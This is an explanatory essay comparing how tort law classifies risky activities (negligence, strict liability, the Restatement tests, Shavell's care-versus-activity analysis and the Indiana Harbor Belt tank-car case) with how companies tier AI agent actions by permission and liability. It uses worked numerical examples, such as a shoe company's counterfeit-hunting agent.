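# Legal risk classification of activities as a model for tiering AI agent actions

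## How law sorts risky activities, and what an AI agent's action is

Legal risk classification is the practice of sorting activities by their danger to other people and giving each class its own rule. A driver pays for the harm that careless driving causes. A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite pays for whatever the blast breaks, careful or not. Nobody may run a nuclear plant without a licence. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as email or payment software, with limited human direction. Companies that build and use them now have to decide which steps an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which the software should block. Courts and economists who study law have worked on how to classify risky activities for more than 150 years, and their criteria are one possible model for these decisions.

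### Four responses to a risky activity

Much of the relevant law is tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever caused the injury. Under its ordinary rule, negligence, the person who caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Care means taking precautions when doing the activity, such as checking the brakes before a drive. If a careful driver causes an accident anyway, the victim bears the loss.

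Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is reasonable in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US appeals decision about a barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

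B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner with a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand also took the burden of this precaution seriously, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

The formula leaves some harm uncompensated. Suppose a storage tank has a 1 in 100 chance each year of bursting and doing $50,000 of damage next door, so the expected loss is $500 a year. If a $200 valve would remove the risk, an owner who doesn't install it is negligent. But if the only remedy costs $800 a year, the owner can go without it and still have taken reasonable care, so the neighbour bears the $50,000 loss if the tank bursts.

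Under strict liability the tank's owner pays in both cases. *Spano v. Perini*, a 1969 New York decision in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, is an example. Contractors digging a tunnel for the city wrecked Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn when they set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet away. Spano never tried to show that they had been careless, and the state's highest court ruled that she did not have to. The ruling overturned an 1893 precedent, in which the court had feared that such a rule would stop landowners from improving their property. The 1969 court thought this missed the point, because Spano wanted compensation, not an end to the blasting. Strict liability leaves the activity lawful but makes whoever carries it out pay for the harm it causes. This gives even careful people a reason to do less of the activity, which a negligence rule does not.

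The other two responses come before any harm. Prior restriction makes the activity conditional on a licence, an approval or a required safeguard. Prohibition, the extreme case, allows the activity under no conditions. Either can apply alongside liability. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) describes a 1931 federal case in which a construction company kept dynamite, at times a thousand pounds of it, in a hut near houses, factories and a hotel. The law forbade storage within a set distance of a dwelling. The dynamite exploded, killing three men and damaging a house more than 900 feet away, beyond the forbidden distance. Although the company had therefore broken no storage rule with respect to that house, the court made it pay for the damage.

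### From a flooded mine to the American tests

The idea of a special class of dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill and had a reservoir built to supply it. Five old mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, lay under the site. As the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts and ran along disused workings into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The engineer and contractor had been careless, but the mill owners took no part in the work and knew of no weakness in the site, so Fletcher could have recovered nothing from them under a pure negligence rule.

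He won, and the Lords approved the rule Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below: a person who for his own purposes brings on to his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns agreed but limited the rule to what he called a "non-natural use" of land. On Boston's reading, later English judges took "natural" to mean ordinary or customary for the place, so the rule might apply to a reservoir but would not apply to a domestic water pipe.

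American courts split over the case. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, but by the 1930s nearly half the states had adopted some version of it. Restatements are meant to reduce this kind of disagreement. They are books by the American Law Institute, founded in 1923, that set out judge-made law as numbered rules with commentary. The American Law Institute (2025) addresses them mainly to courts and describes them as reflecting the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court", which leaves the drafters some room to improve the law. Restatements are not legislation. Gonzaga University School of Law's *Restatements*, a library guide, classes them as the secondary sources to which judges usually give the most weight.

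In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts, whose chief drafter was Francis Bohlen, attached strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities. An activity qualified if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even "the utmost care" could not eliminate, and if it was "not a matter of common usage". Bohlen's examples were explosives, oil wells and aviation. He included aviation because even the best aeroplane of the day might crash onto someone's house. Cars did not qualify, partly because so many people drove them. Case law gave little support to the second condition, and Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, concludes that the American Law Institute's advisers devised it themselves.

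William Prosser, who led the next revision, thought Bohlen had ignored the lesson of the reservoir, that danger depends on surroundings. His 1958 draft changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and required the activity to be in an unsuitable place. The advisers objected that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere. Prosser decided that no definition could cover both atomic energy and "a water tank in the wrong place", so he replaced the definition with a list of factors for a court to weigh. He told the Institute's members in 1964 that he did "not like this section", because it was so indefinite, but they approved it. It appeared in 1977 as § 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

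The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, returned to a definition. Its § 20 sets two requirements for an abnormally dangerous activity. People must be able to foresee a "highly significant risk" of physical harm from it, one that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and the activity must be "not one of common usage". The table compares the six older factors, which Open Casebook reproduces in full, with the newer test.

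| Factor in § 520 of the Second | Place in § 20 of the Third |
|---|---|
| (a) "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their chattels (movable goods) | Part of "highly significant risk" |
| (b) "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great" | Part of "highly significant risk" |
| (c) "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care" | Kept: the risk must remain when everyone takes reasonable care |
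| (d) how far the activity is from being "a matter of common usage" | Kept, as the second requirement |
| (e) "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on" | No words of its own |
| (f) how far the activity's dangers outweigh "its value to the community" | Gone; the commentary rejects value as a direct factor |

Under the Second Restatement, a court weighs all six factors together, and a strong showing on some can make up for the absence of others. Under the Third, an activity must meet both requirements to be in the class.

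Judge Richard Posner found a case from 1822 that fits all six of the older factors. A balloonist came down by accident in a New York vegetable garden, and he paid for the crop that was trampled by the crowd rushing to help him. Such accidents were likely and could have been grave, and no skill then available could steer a balloon to a chosen spot. Few people flew balloons, a crowded city was a poor place to do it, and the community could manage without the sport. For the newer test, *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, gives the example of a farmer who burns straw off his fields. Even with every reasonable precaution, about one in ten such fires escapes and does substantial damage. Burning straw seems to meet the first requirement easily, but whether it meets the second depends on how many people in the district do it.

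Even where strict liability applies, it covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In an illustration from the Second, the keeper of an escaped bear is strictly liable if the bear mauls someone, but if it falls asleep on a dark road and a careful motorist runs into it, the motorist has to prove negligence. Under the Third, strict liability also doesn't protect people who came close to the danger for some benefit of their own. A neighbour injured by an escaped zoo animal has a strict liability claim, but an injured visitor to the zoo must show that the zoo was careless.

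What holds these rules together is less clear than their wording. The drafters of the Third conceded that there is "no single theory for strict liability in tort". Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, working from a 2005 draft, calls this "unduly pessimistic". He finds six reasons in the commentary and accepts five. Two are economic: strict liability can improve both the care people take and the amount of the activity they choose to do. The others concern fairness, for instance that the injurer imposed a risk the victim did not impose in return, or took a benefit the victim did not share. (The reason he rejects is that the injurer was the "exclusive" cause of the harm. An accident needs a victim on the scene as well.)

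Simons himself objects that the rules are much narrower than the reasons given for them. A driver imposes a one-sided risk on a pedestrian who has never owned a car, yet driving stays under negligence because it is common. A golf course that sends balls over the fence also seems to fit the reasons for strict liability. In some states, blasting is the only activity that has ever qualified. Simons suspects that judges accept strict liability mainly where its burden is modest, and he wants the Institute to be more open about this. He also allows that a Restatement starts from decided cases and looks for justifications afterwards, so a loose fit is unsurprising. That defence may serve a court with a century of precedent, but it is of little use to someone applying the scheme in a field with no precedents, who will have to decide whether to borrow the narrow rules or the broader reasons behind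 them.

### Agents, actions and permission tiers

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and breaks them into three parts: a language model, a set of instructions, and tools. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that searches a customer database or sends an email. In a tool call, the model produces a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the details, and the surrounding program runs the request and returns the result. An action here is a single step by which an agent reads or changes something outside itself, and a typical tool call is one action.

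An online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent takes three actions: it looks up the order, sends an apology and refunds $40. The company that trained the model is the developer. The shop is the operator, because it put the agent to work and chose its tasks and permissions. The shop has good reason to treat the three actions differently, since looking up an order changes nothing, a mistaken apology is easy to correct, and a mistaken refund may be hard to get back. It might let the agent read orders and answer customers freely, allow it refunds of up to $50, and send anything larger to an employee. These rules divide the agent's actions into tiers. A tier is a class of agent actions that share the same rule on permission, supervision or payment.

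Real schemes look much like this. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it only reads data or also writes it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It lists cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments as examples of actions that should go to a human "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

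Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has what its documentation calls a "tiered permission system". The agent can read files without asking but needs approval before it edits them or runs most commands. Users can add rules that allow an action, ask first or deny it. Deny rules override ask rules, which override allow rules. In one mode, a program called a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic stresses that the surrounding program enforces the rules, not the model, so a written instruction can change what the agent attempts but not what it is able to do.

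These tiers cover only two of the four legal responses. An ask rule is a prior restriction, and a deny rule is a prohibition. The other two responses, negligence and strict liability, determine who pays when an allowed action goes wrong, which no permission setting does. Courts also classify a whole activity, such as blasting or driving, while a permission rule applies to one command at one moment. The same delete command may remove a scratch file or a company's only copy of its accounts. It is an open question whether criteria that judges and scholars developed for blasting and reservoirs can sort the actions of software.

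## Care and the level of activity

Anyone who does something risky decides how carefully to do it and how much of it to do. A driver, for example, can slow down at crossings and can also take fewer trips. A negligence rule gives the driver a strong reason to slow down but hardly any reason to drive less. Shavell (1980) formalized this observation in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, and the argument is now a standard economic case for holding people liable for all the harm they cause through some activities.

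### Why careful people do too much

The argument starts with care alone. In the compact version that Shavell (2005) gives in *Liability for Accidents*, x is what an injurer spends on care each time, h is the harm if there is an accident, and p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending. Extra care lowers the chance, but by less and less. Doing the activity once therefore costs society, on average,

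x + p(x)h

The best level of care, x*, makes this sum as small as possible.

A hypothetical shoe company uses an AI agent to find counterfeits of its shoes on an online marketplace and have the listings taken down. Each run is one sweep of the site. If a run goes wrong, honest sellers lose their listings and $100 of income. The company can pay someone to check the agent's list before it goes to the marketplace.

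| Spending on checks per run | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to sellers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 | $10 |
| $1 | 4% | $4 | $5 |
| $2.50 | 3% | $3 | $5.50 |

The best level of care is $1. Under strict liability the company pays for the checks and for any harm, so it bears the full amount in the last column and chooses $1. Under negligence, suppose the court treats $1 of checking as reasonable care. A company that spends nothing is liable and expects to pay $10 a run. A company that spends $1 owes nothing when a run goes wrong and would gain nothing by spending more, so it chooses $1 again. Both rules can therefore produce the best level of care, a result that Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown. The court has more to do under negligence, because it has to work out the best level of care and find out what the company did, whereas under strict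 liability it only has to measure the harm.

Shavell then lets the injurer choose z, the number of times to do the activity. The total benefit, b(z), grows more slowly as z rises. Society gains most when

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

is largest. That means stopping when one more round would bring in less than x* + p(x*)h, the cost of care plus the harm that remains in spite of it. A strictly liable injurer pays both costs and stops at the right point. A careful injurer under negligence pays only x*, and so carries on until one more round would bring in less than x*. The remaining harm falls on other people every time.

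This conclusion assumes that courts ask whether the defendant was careful but not whether the defendant should have done less of the activity. In Shavell's example, careful drivers go out on a whim because they don't have to pay for injuries to pedestrians.

Suppose the shoe company could run its agent five times a day. The first run catches the most damaging fakes, and each later run catches less. This figure is also invented.

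| Run | Worth to the company | Cost of care | Expected harm to sellers | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | $1 | $4 | $7 |
| 2 | $9 | $1 | $4 | $4 |
| 3 | $6 | $1 | $4 | $1 |
| 4 | $4 | $1 | $4 | −$1 |
| 5 | $2 | $1 | $4 | −$3 |

Under negligence, the company does every run worth more than the $1 of checking, so it does all five. It keeps $28, the sellers lose $20, and the net social gain is $8. Under strict liability, each run costs the company $5, so it stops after three, and the net social gain is $12. The company is $16 a day worse off than under negligence, but the sellers are $20 better off.

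A court that could only set a standard of care could still reduce the extra runs. In his 1980 paper, Shavell finds that the best standard under negligence is usually stricter than x*, because costly care makes the activity less attractive. If the court required $2.50 of checking, the company would drop the fifth run. Four runs at a total cost of $5.50 each would leave a net gain of $9, more than $8 but still well below $12.

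The same reasoning applies when the injurer sells the activity to others. Under negligence, careful taxi firms don't have to pay for accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the harm to pedestrians, and some passengers walk instead, without anyone having to decide that there are too many taxis.

In his equations, Shavell assumes that injurers can pay for all the harm they cause and that the benefits of the activity go to the people who choose it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. He also assumes, at this stage, that only the injurer's behaviour affects the risk.

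### When victims can also do less

The more pedestrians walk beside traffic, the more accidents there are. Under negligence, pedestrians bear the losses from accidents with careful drivers, so they have a reason to walk less, while drivers drive too much. Strict liability usually comes with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims. Under that rule, drivers drive the right amount, but careful pedestrians are always compensated and so walk too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can lead both to the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible.

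Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell uses this to explain why strict liability applies to explosives and wild animals. Keeping a tiger is unusual and easy to single out, while the neighbours are only going about their daily lives, which nobody would want to limit.

Many people whom AI agents could harm are in the neighbours' position. Someone whose marketplace listing disappears, or whose bank details an agent emails to a stranger, was engaged in an ordinary activity and could hardly have done less of it. By contrast, a business that opens its ordering system to other companies' agents can limit the number of orders it accepts or close the system at night. The case for strict liability is weaker when the victim has this kind of control.

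Shavell's argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. Diners who know how likely a restaurant meal is to poison them add this risk to the price and eat out the right number of times, even under negligence. Strict liability does better only when they misjudge the risk. With durable goods it can even do harm, because a lawnmower owner who receives compensation for every injury has no reason to mow less often. An operator whose own agent destroys its files is in the same position as a customer. If the developer had to pay for the loss, the operator would have less reason to limit the agent's use. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest when agents harm outsiders, such as the honest sellers.

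### Whether courts really ignore activity

Shavell argued that courts leave the amount of activity out of the standard of care because they wouldn't know how to set the right amount. A court can decide that a driver should have slowed for a bend, but to decide how many miles the driver should have driven that year, it would have to know what the trips were worth. It might also have trouble finding out how many miles the driver had driven. He acknowledged that courts do judge activity when the right amount is obvious, and gave the example of "coming to the nuisance", a doctrine that counts against people who move in beside an existing nuisance and then sue over it.

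Gilles (1992), in *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*, argues that American courts use negligence law to regulate activity levels far more often than scholars had recognised. He says that when it would cost too much to weigh every detail of a defendant's conduct, courts turn to general rules about whether an activity is reasonable at a given time, place or scale. A court can apply such a rule without working out, for example, how many miles a particular person should drive.

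Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, thinks the distinction is faulty. A man cycling home can take a short route along a highway or a longer, safer cycle track. Using the highway less often looks like a lower level of activity, but taking the track is also care, since it takes longer and reduces the risk. The same goes for a railway that runs fewer trains. Dari Mattiacci concludes that an act counts as care if the court examines it when deciding whether someone was negligent, and as activity if it doesn't, regardless of the nature of the act. He cites an 1871 New York case in which a man went on to railway tracks to save a child and died under a train. The jury did not find him careless, though a commentator wrote in 1915 that the result would have been different if he had been trying to save a kitten. Going on to the tracks seems to be a choice of activity,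 yet the jury considered it when deciding whether he was careless.

Courts sometimes leave conduct out of their assessment of negligence because it can't be proved. Texting while driving is plainly careless, but Shavell (2018) points out that drivers may still do it under a negligence rule because they expect nobody to be able to prove it. Strict liability would discourage texting without requiring proof of it. It is similarly hard to prove how often a driver checks the mirror.

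These criticisms apply more to Shavell's labels than to his argument. He wrote in 1980 that the level of activity mattered only because the standard of care omitted it, and that negligence would also fail to control anything else the standard omitted, such as a firm's research into safer technology. Negligence still fails to control whatever courts don't examine, but the critics show that what courts leave unexamined can change, and that it can shrink when evidence becomes cheaper to obtain.

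### Counting what an agent does

An AI agent's level of activity consists of how often it runs, how many copies work at once, how many hours they work and what permissions they hold. Permissions raise the same problem as the cyclist example, because an operator who withdraws an agent's access to a payment account is both taking a precaution and reducing the level of activity.

Software can record most of this. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, treats a complete timestamped log as the main evidence in court. The log would cover the user's inputs, the agent's outputs and intermediate reasoning, each tool call and each change to the system. Few drivers could produce a similar record of a year of trips. A log could show a court that the shoe company's agent swept the site five times on one day, that the fifth sweep found almost nothing, and that the company had seen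 this pattern for weeks. If the court took this into account, the number of runs would become a question of care under Dari Mattiacci's definition.

To resolve Shavell's difficulty, a court must know how many runs there should have been as well as how many there were. *Operational Agency* (2026), which deals with fault in AI systems, suggests that a system's own risk assessments could supply the probability and the loss that Judge Hand's formula requires. If the shoe company's agent had estimated $4 of harm per run, a court could compare that figure with the $2 the last run was worth. But the estimate might be badly wrong, and the $2 does not appear in any log, because the value of a run depends on the company's business. Valuing thousands of small runs would be much the same task for a court as judging a year of car journeys. Dari Mattiacci's own model suggests that courts should leave out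 precautions that cost a lot to verify and prevent little harm.

An operator can ask, without waiting for a court, whether each run would still be worth doing if the operator had to pay for the harm that remains after reasonable care. The shoe company could charge its own anti-fraud team $4 a run and see which runs the team still wanted. Ordinary permission settings don't control the number of runs, because a rule that allows a command applies to each use separately, so the thousandth use is allowed on the same terms as the first. Controlling the number requires a limit such as a daily cap or a budget.

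Setting such a cap requires some idea of how harm grows with use. Shavell assumed for convenience that doubling the activity doubles the expected harm. He thought his conclusions would hold under a more general relationship, but he still assumed that more activity means more accidents. Garoupa and Ulen (2013), in *The Economics of Activity Levels in Tort Liability and Regulation*, question even that assumption. An agent could become safer with use if its operator studies and corrects its early mistakes. It could also become more dangerous as more copies run, because the copies share the same faults. *Operational Agency* also cites a warning that systems of many agents can fall into feedback loops that no single agent was designed to produce. The fiftieth copy may therefore add more risk than the second, and a flat charge per run would not reflect this.

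A negligence rule can also lead to too little activity. Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, imagine a factory that could end its pollution by raising its smokestack, at a cost of $120 whatever its output. At low output it makes $1,000 and does $110 of harm. At high output it makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm. The taller stack costs more than the harm it would prevent at low output, so a court wouldn't require it. A court would require it at high output, which would leave the factory with $980. The factory therefore keeps output low, and the net gain to society is $890 after subtracting the neighbours' loss, rather than the $980 it would be at high output with the taller stack.

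This may be common with agents, because many of their safeguards have a fixed cost. A company builds a test environment or a monitoring system once, however often the agent runs. A small operator might keep its agent's use just below the level at which a court would expect such a safeguard. Strict liability removes this incentive, since the factory would pay the $110 even at low output and would do better to expand and build the stack. A tier based on the number of runs could bring the problem back if operators stopped just below the threshold for a compulsory safeguard.

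### Developer or operator

The shoe company decides how often to run its agent, but the developer decides how safe each run is. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Shavell assumes the same division for self-driving cars, in which the manufacturer determines how safe the car is and the traveller decides how far to go. If the manufacturer has to pay for the harm its cars do to others, he expects it to charge travellers by the mile, so its liability would also affect how far they go.

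Making the developer strictly liable reduces overuse only if the operator pays more for using the agent more. Suppose the developer of the shoe company's agent has to pay the sellers for their losses. If the developer adds the expected $4 loss to the price of each run, the company does three runs. If the developer instead adds $20 a day to a flat subscription, another run still costs the company only $1 of checking, so it does all five. The company would rather pay the subscription than stop using the agent, since five runs leave it with $28 before the fee.

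*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) relies on a similar effect. Under its rule, a careless operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays when both were careful. This gives the manufacturer a reason to invest in safety research, and Guerra, Parisi and Pi expect the manufacturer's liability to "percolate" to operators and bring robot use to the right level. But in their equations a careful operator pays only for care, as under ordinary negligence, so any restraint on use has to come from what the manufacturer charges. The rule covers robots that a person can still direct, override or at least maintain, so it would fit many AI agents.

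Paying the victim creates a further problem when each party is both injurer and victim. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each owner pays for the other's loss, each is still out $25,000, the same as with no liability, even though the accident cost $50,000 in total. Shavell proposes that the owners pay the damages to the state instead, so that each bears the full $50,000. Guerra and colleagues object that victims who receive nothing have little reason to sue. If two companies' AI purchasing agents damaged each other's orders, the payments would offset each other in the same way, and strict liability between the companies would do little to make either run its agent less.

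Sometimes neither company directly chooses the amount of activity. In a hypothetical case in *Acting with AI*, a user asks an agent for help with networking at Davos. The agent finds contacts, writes to them, negotiates and commits the user to paying for a sponsorship. The user chose the goal, but the agent chose how many people to approach and what to promise them. The paper proposes that the court ask whether the interface gave the user a real chance to check the payment first. Agents can also start other agents, a risk that *Operational Agency* mentions. In such cases, whoever can limit spending or the number of agents controls the level of activity, and that may be the developer, the operator or both.

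Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes asking who can reduce the risk that remains and who can insure against it. For agents, both the developer and the operator will often be able to reduce that risk, the developer by lowering the harm per run and the operator by lowering the number of runs.

### Releasing a model as a choice of activity

Deciding whether to release a model at all is a major choice about the developer's level of activity. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence law can't cover this choice. Courts look for a precaution that the defendant should have added, he wrote, and no such precaution exists if a model does harm through behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a careful developer would not be liable.

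Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Shavell's point about driving. If a trucker takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier, hardly any judge would let a jury find this negligent, even though it puts more pedestrians at risk. But he rejects Weil's extension of this point to AI. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can be described as too much activity or as a lack of care in developing models, and he finds the second description more natural.

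He adds that courts can find an activity negligent under either description. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case, the court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case from 1951, the cricket club won because the risk from its ground was so small, but Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims, out of deference to social norms or doubt about their own competence. Ramakrishnan answers that social norms tolerate a scenic drive but not the release of a dangerous AI system whose maker can't control it. In the suits he found over a model's dangerous behaviour, developers say they took reasonable precautions, and none says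 the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Those are statements by defendants, not rulings, so they show what lawyers expect judges and juries to accept. Even so, his argument is persuasive about release, where a court can give a yes or no answer. His precedents likewise deal with whether a company should sell a drug at all and when a club should stop using a ground altogether. They help much less with an operator that runs an acceptable agent too often. A court willing to hold a developer negligent for releasing a model would still struggle to explain why the shoe company's third run was reasonable and its fourth was not.

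## Risk that remains after reasonable care

Even when the shoe company takes the best level of care, each run of its agent causes an expected $4 of harm to honest sellers. This $4 is residual risk, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. US courts usually use residual risk to decide whether an activity comes under strict liability.

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, and it can be small even when an activity is very dangerous. Suppose a leak from a tanker of acid would do $10 million of damage. If careless shippers have a leak once in 1,000 trips, the expected harm is $10,000 a trip. If careful shippers have one only once in 10 million trips, the residual risk is $1 a trip. Now suppose a farmer burns straw, and one fire in ten escapes however careful he is. If an escaped fire does $5,000 of damage, the residual risk is $500 a fire. A negligence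 rule works well for the acid, despite the greater potential harm, because almost every leak is somebody's fault and that person has to pay. Under the same rule, the farmer's neighbours would bear nearly all their losses.

### The leaking tank car

American law students usually learn this distinction from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. On 2 January 1979, American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a raw material for acrylic fibres, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana, bound for another of its plants in New Jersey. One railway took the car to Chicago, where it waited for another railway in the yard of a small switching line, the Indiana Harbor Belt. On 9 January, two of the line's workers saw liquid pouring from the bottom of the car.

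Acrylonitrile is poisonous and may cause cancer, and a spark can ignite its vapour at temperatures above 30°F. Workers climbed on top of the car to close the valve, using brass tools to avoid sparks. About 4,000 gallons escaped, and some 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours. The state's environmental agency considered more than 10 parts per million in groundwater highly unsafe, and the first readings under the yard were 8,000 parts per million. The clean-up cost the switching line $981,022.75, and it sued Cyanamid for the money.

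The tank car in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* was in poor repair. Cyanamid's seal on the valve box was unbroken, but the valve inside was open, with a nut and some bolts missing, and the outlet pipe had snapped at an old weld. Judge Moran (1987) wondered why the railroad did not press its negligence claim, which seemed strong to him. Because the railroad had sought judgment only on strict liability, he had to decide whether shipping acrylonitrile through a Chicago suburb was abnormally dangerous.

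Cyanamid came close to admitting fault when it argued that proper maintenance of its own car would have prevented the leak. If so, care could eliminate the risk, and factor (c) in the Second Restatement's list would count against strict liability. Moran answered that he had to judge the activity of shipping the chemical, not of shipping it in a faulty car. Even a sound car can derail because of a hidden defect or a storm. He accepted that careful shippers seldom have spills. But a spill could poison, burn or explode, and he thought the potential harm was so great that the risk was high unless the chance of a spill was "almost nil". He gave even more weight to the homes beside the yard, and he awarded the railroad the full amount.

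The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his ruling in 1990. Judge Posner wrote the opinion, which appears in full in Open Casebook, and suggested starting with factor (c). He saw no need to depart from the ordinary rule of negligence when people can avoid an accident by being careful. Strict liability is for accidents that care can't prevent but that a change of place, method or scale might. Acrylonitrile doesn't corrode valves, so Posner concluded that somebody had been careless, whether Cyanamid, the owner of the car, the railway that hauled it or the switching line itself. He thought the threat of a negligence suit was enough to deter such carelessness. He called it a truism to find that some risk always remains, because "anything can happen". He asked instead how likely a well-maintained car was to spill, and on the evidence before him he thought the danger negligible.

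Posner also doubted that strict liability would change how anyone shipped chemicals. Acrylonitrile ranked 53rd in a table of the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carry in the largest volumes, so the lower court's reasoning would apply to at least the 52 above it. Because railway lines meet in big cities, sending chemicals around the cities would mean longer trips, often on worse track, and perhaps more accidents. Cyanamid, the shipper, was a chemical company and so badly placed to plan railway routes. The railway's lawyers had stressed how toxic and flammable acrylonitrile is, but Posner held that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". Running a gas well, for example, is not an ultrahazardous activity, even though natural gas is also toxic and flammable.

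The two judges disagreed mainly about what it means to eliminate a risk. Moran thought the chance of a spill had to be close to zero, given the harm a spill could do, while Posner thought it was enough that careful handling made a spill very unlikely. Neither cited a figure for how often well-kept tank cars leak, although both arguments depend on that rate.

### What the switching line could not prove

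Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks Posner reached a sensible result through bad reasoning. He agrees that negligence and strict liability will deter the same accidents if careful shippers have no spills. But that is no reason to prefer negligence, and the choice can matter a great deal to the victim. When the case went back to the lower court, the switching line was denied judgment on its negligence claim after Cyanamid offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. When several companies have handled the thing that failed, the victim may be unable to prove whose fault the accident was, even if it was plainly someone's.

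Sykes also objects to factor (c) itself. A large residual risk makes the choice of rule more important, because somebody has to bear it, but it doesn't determine who that should be. If injurers always pay, potential victims have less reason to avoid the danger. This matters little when a balloonist lands in a vegetable garden, because people wouldn't give up gardening to avoid balloons. It matters more when people are choosing whether to live beside a railway yard. Sykes would have decided the case on the simpler ground that the switching line had accepted the risk and could have charged for it. The line knew what was in the car, took a fee for the use of its tracks and was itself in the business of moving acrylonitrile through a city.

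The opinion has also drawn criticism from people who want courts to apply strict liability more widely. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023), an essay in the *Connecticut Law Review*, argues that the opinion has led courts to avoid strict liability even for businesses that impose high risks on others.

Sykes's points about victims' behaviour and accepted risk barely apply to outsiders such as the honest sellers, but his argument about proof applies fully. A developer, an operator, the marketplace and the maker of the software that connects them may all be involved in a wrongly deleted listing, and each can blame the others.

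### How factor (c) became a barrier

Blasting is the standard example of a risk that care can't remove. *Ind. Harbor Belt R. Co. v. Am. Cyanamid Co* (N.D. Ill. 1981), an earlier ruling in the tank-car case, recounts *City of Joliet v. Harwood* (1877), in which a contractor building a sewer for the city used all due care and still damaged the property next door. The court made the city pay because the work was "intrinsically dangerous, however carefully or skillfully done". The shock that breaks the rock can also crack the neighbour's wall, so the only way to remove all the danger is not to blast. Strict liability can still do some good because, as Posner pointed out, a blaster who has to pay for the damage has a reason to consider using a wrecking ball instead.

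Few other activities have passed the test. Boston reviewed about 100 decisions from 35 years and found that plaintiffs rarely win. Courts are supposed to weigh all six factors in the Second Restatement, but he found that factor (c), whether reasonable care can "eliminate" the risk, nearly always decides the case. In practice, judges ask whether care can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They usually decide that it can, without any evidence in the record, because they generally believe people can make almost anything safe. They also treat safety regulations as a sign that care can control the risk.

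Courts also define the activity broadly. No amount of care makes a leaking underground petrol tank harmless, but if the activity is storing petrol underground, a careful owner can use a tank that doesn't leak. Defining the activity this broadly would also protect companies that use AI agents. Emailing a customer's bank details to a stranger is dangerous however carefully one does it, but a judge who treats the activity as sending email will nearly always find some check that would have stopped the message.

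Even a plaintiff who establishes factor (c) may lose on the other factors. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, the Washington Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability for gas pipelines. Pearson agreed that care could control the risk, but said he would have refused even if it could not, because common usage, place and value did not support strict liability.

### When nobody can prove fault

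When care prevents almost every accident, victims must prove that someone was careless to be compensated. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a petrol truck exploded in Washington State and killed a motorist. By Posner's account, the court stressed that the explosion had destroyed the evidence needed to show whether anyone had been negligent. Without strict liability, the company would have avoided paying because the explosion was so destructive.

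Posner first suggested that the plaintiff could have relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that careful people rarely have. Later in the same opinion he withdrew the suggestion, because roads are so hazardous that a petrol truck might well blow up even with a careful driver.

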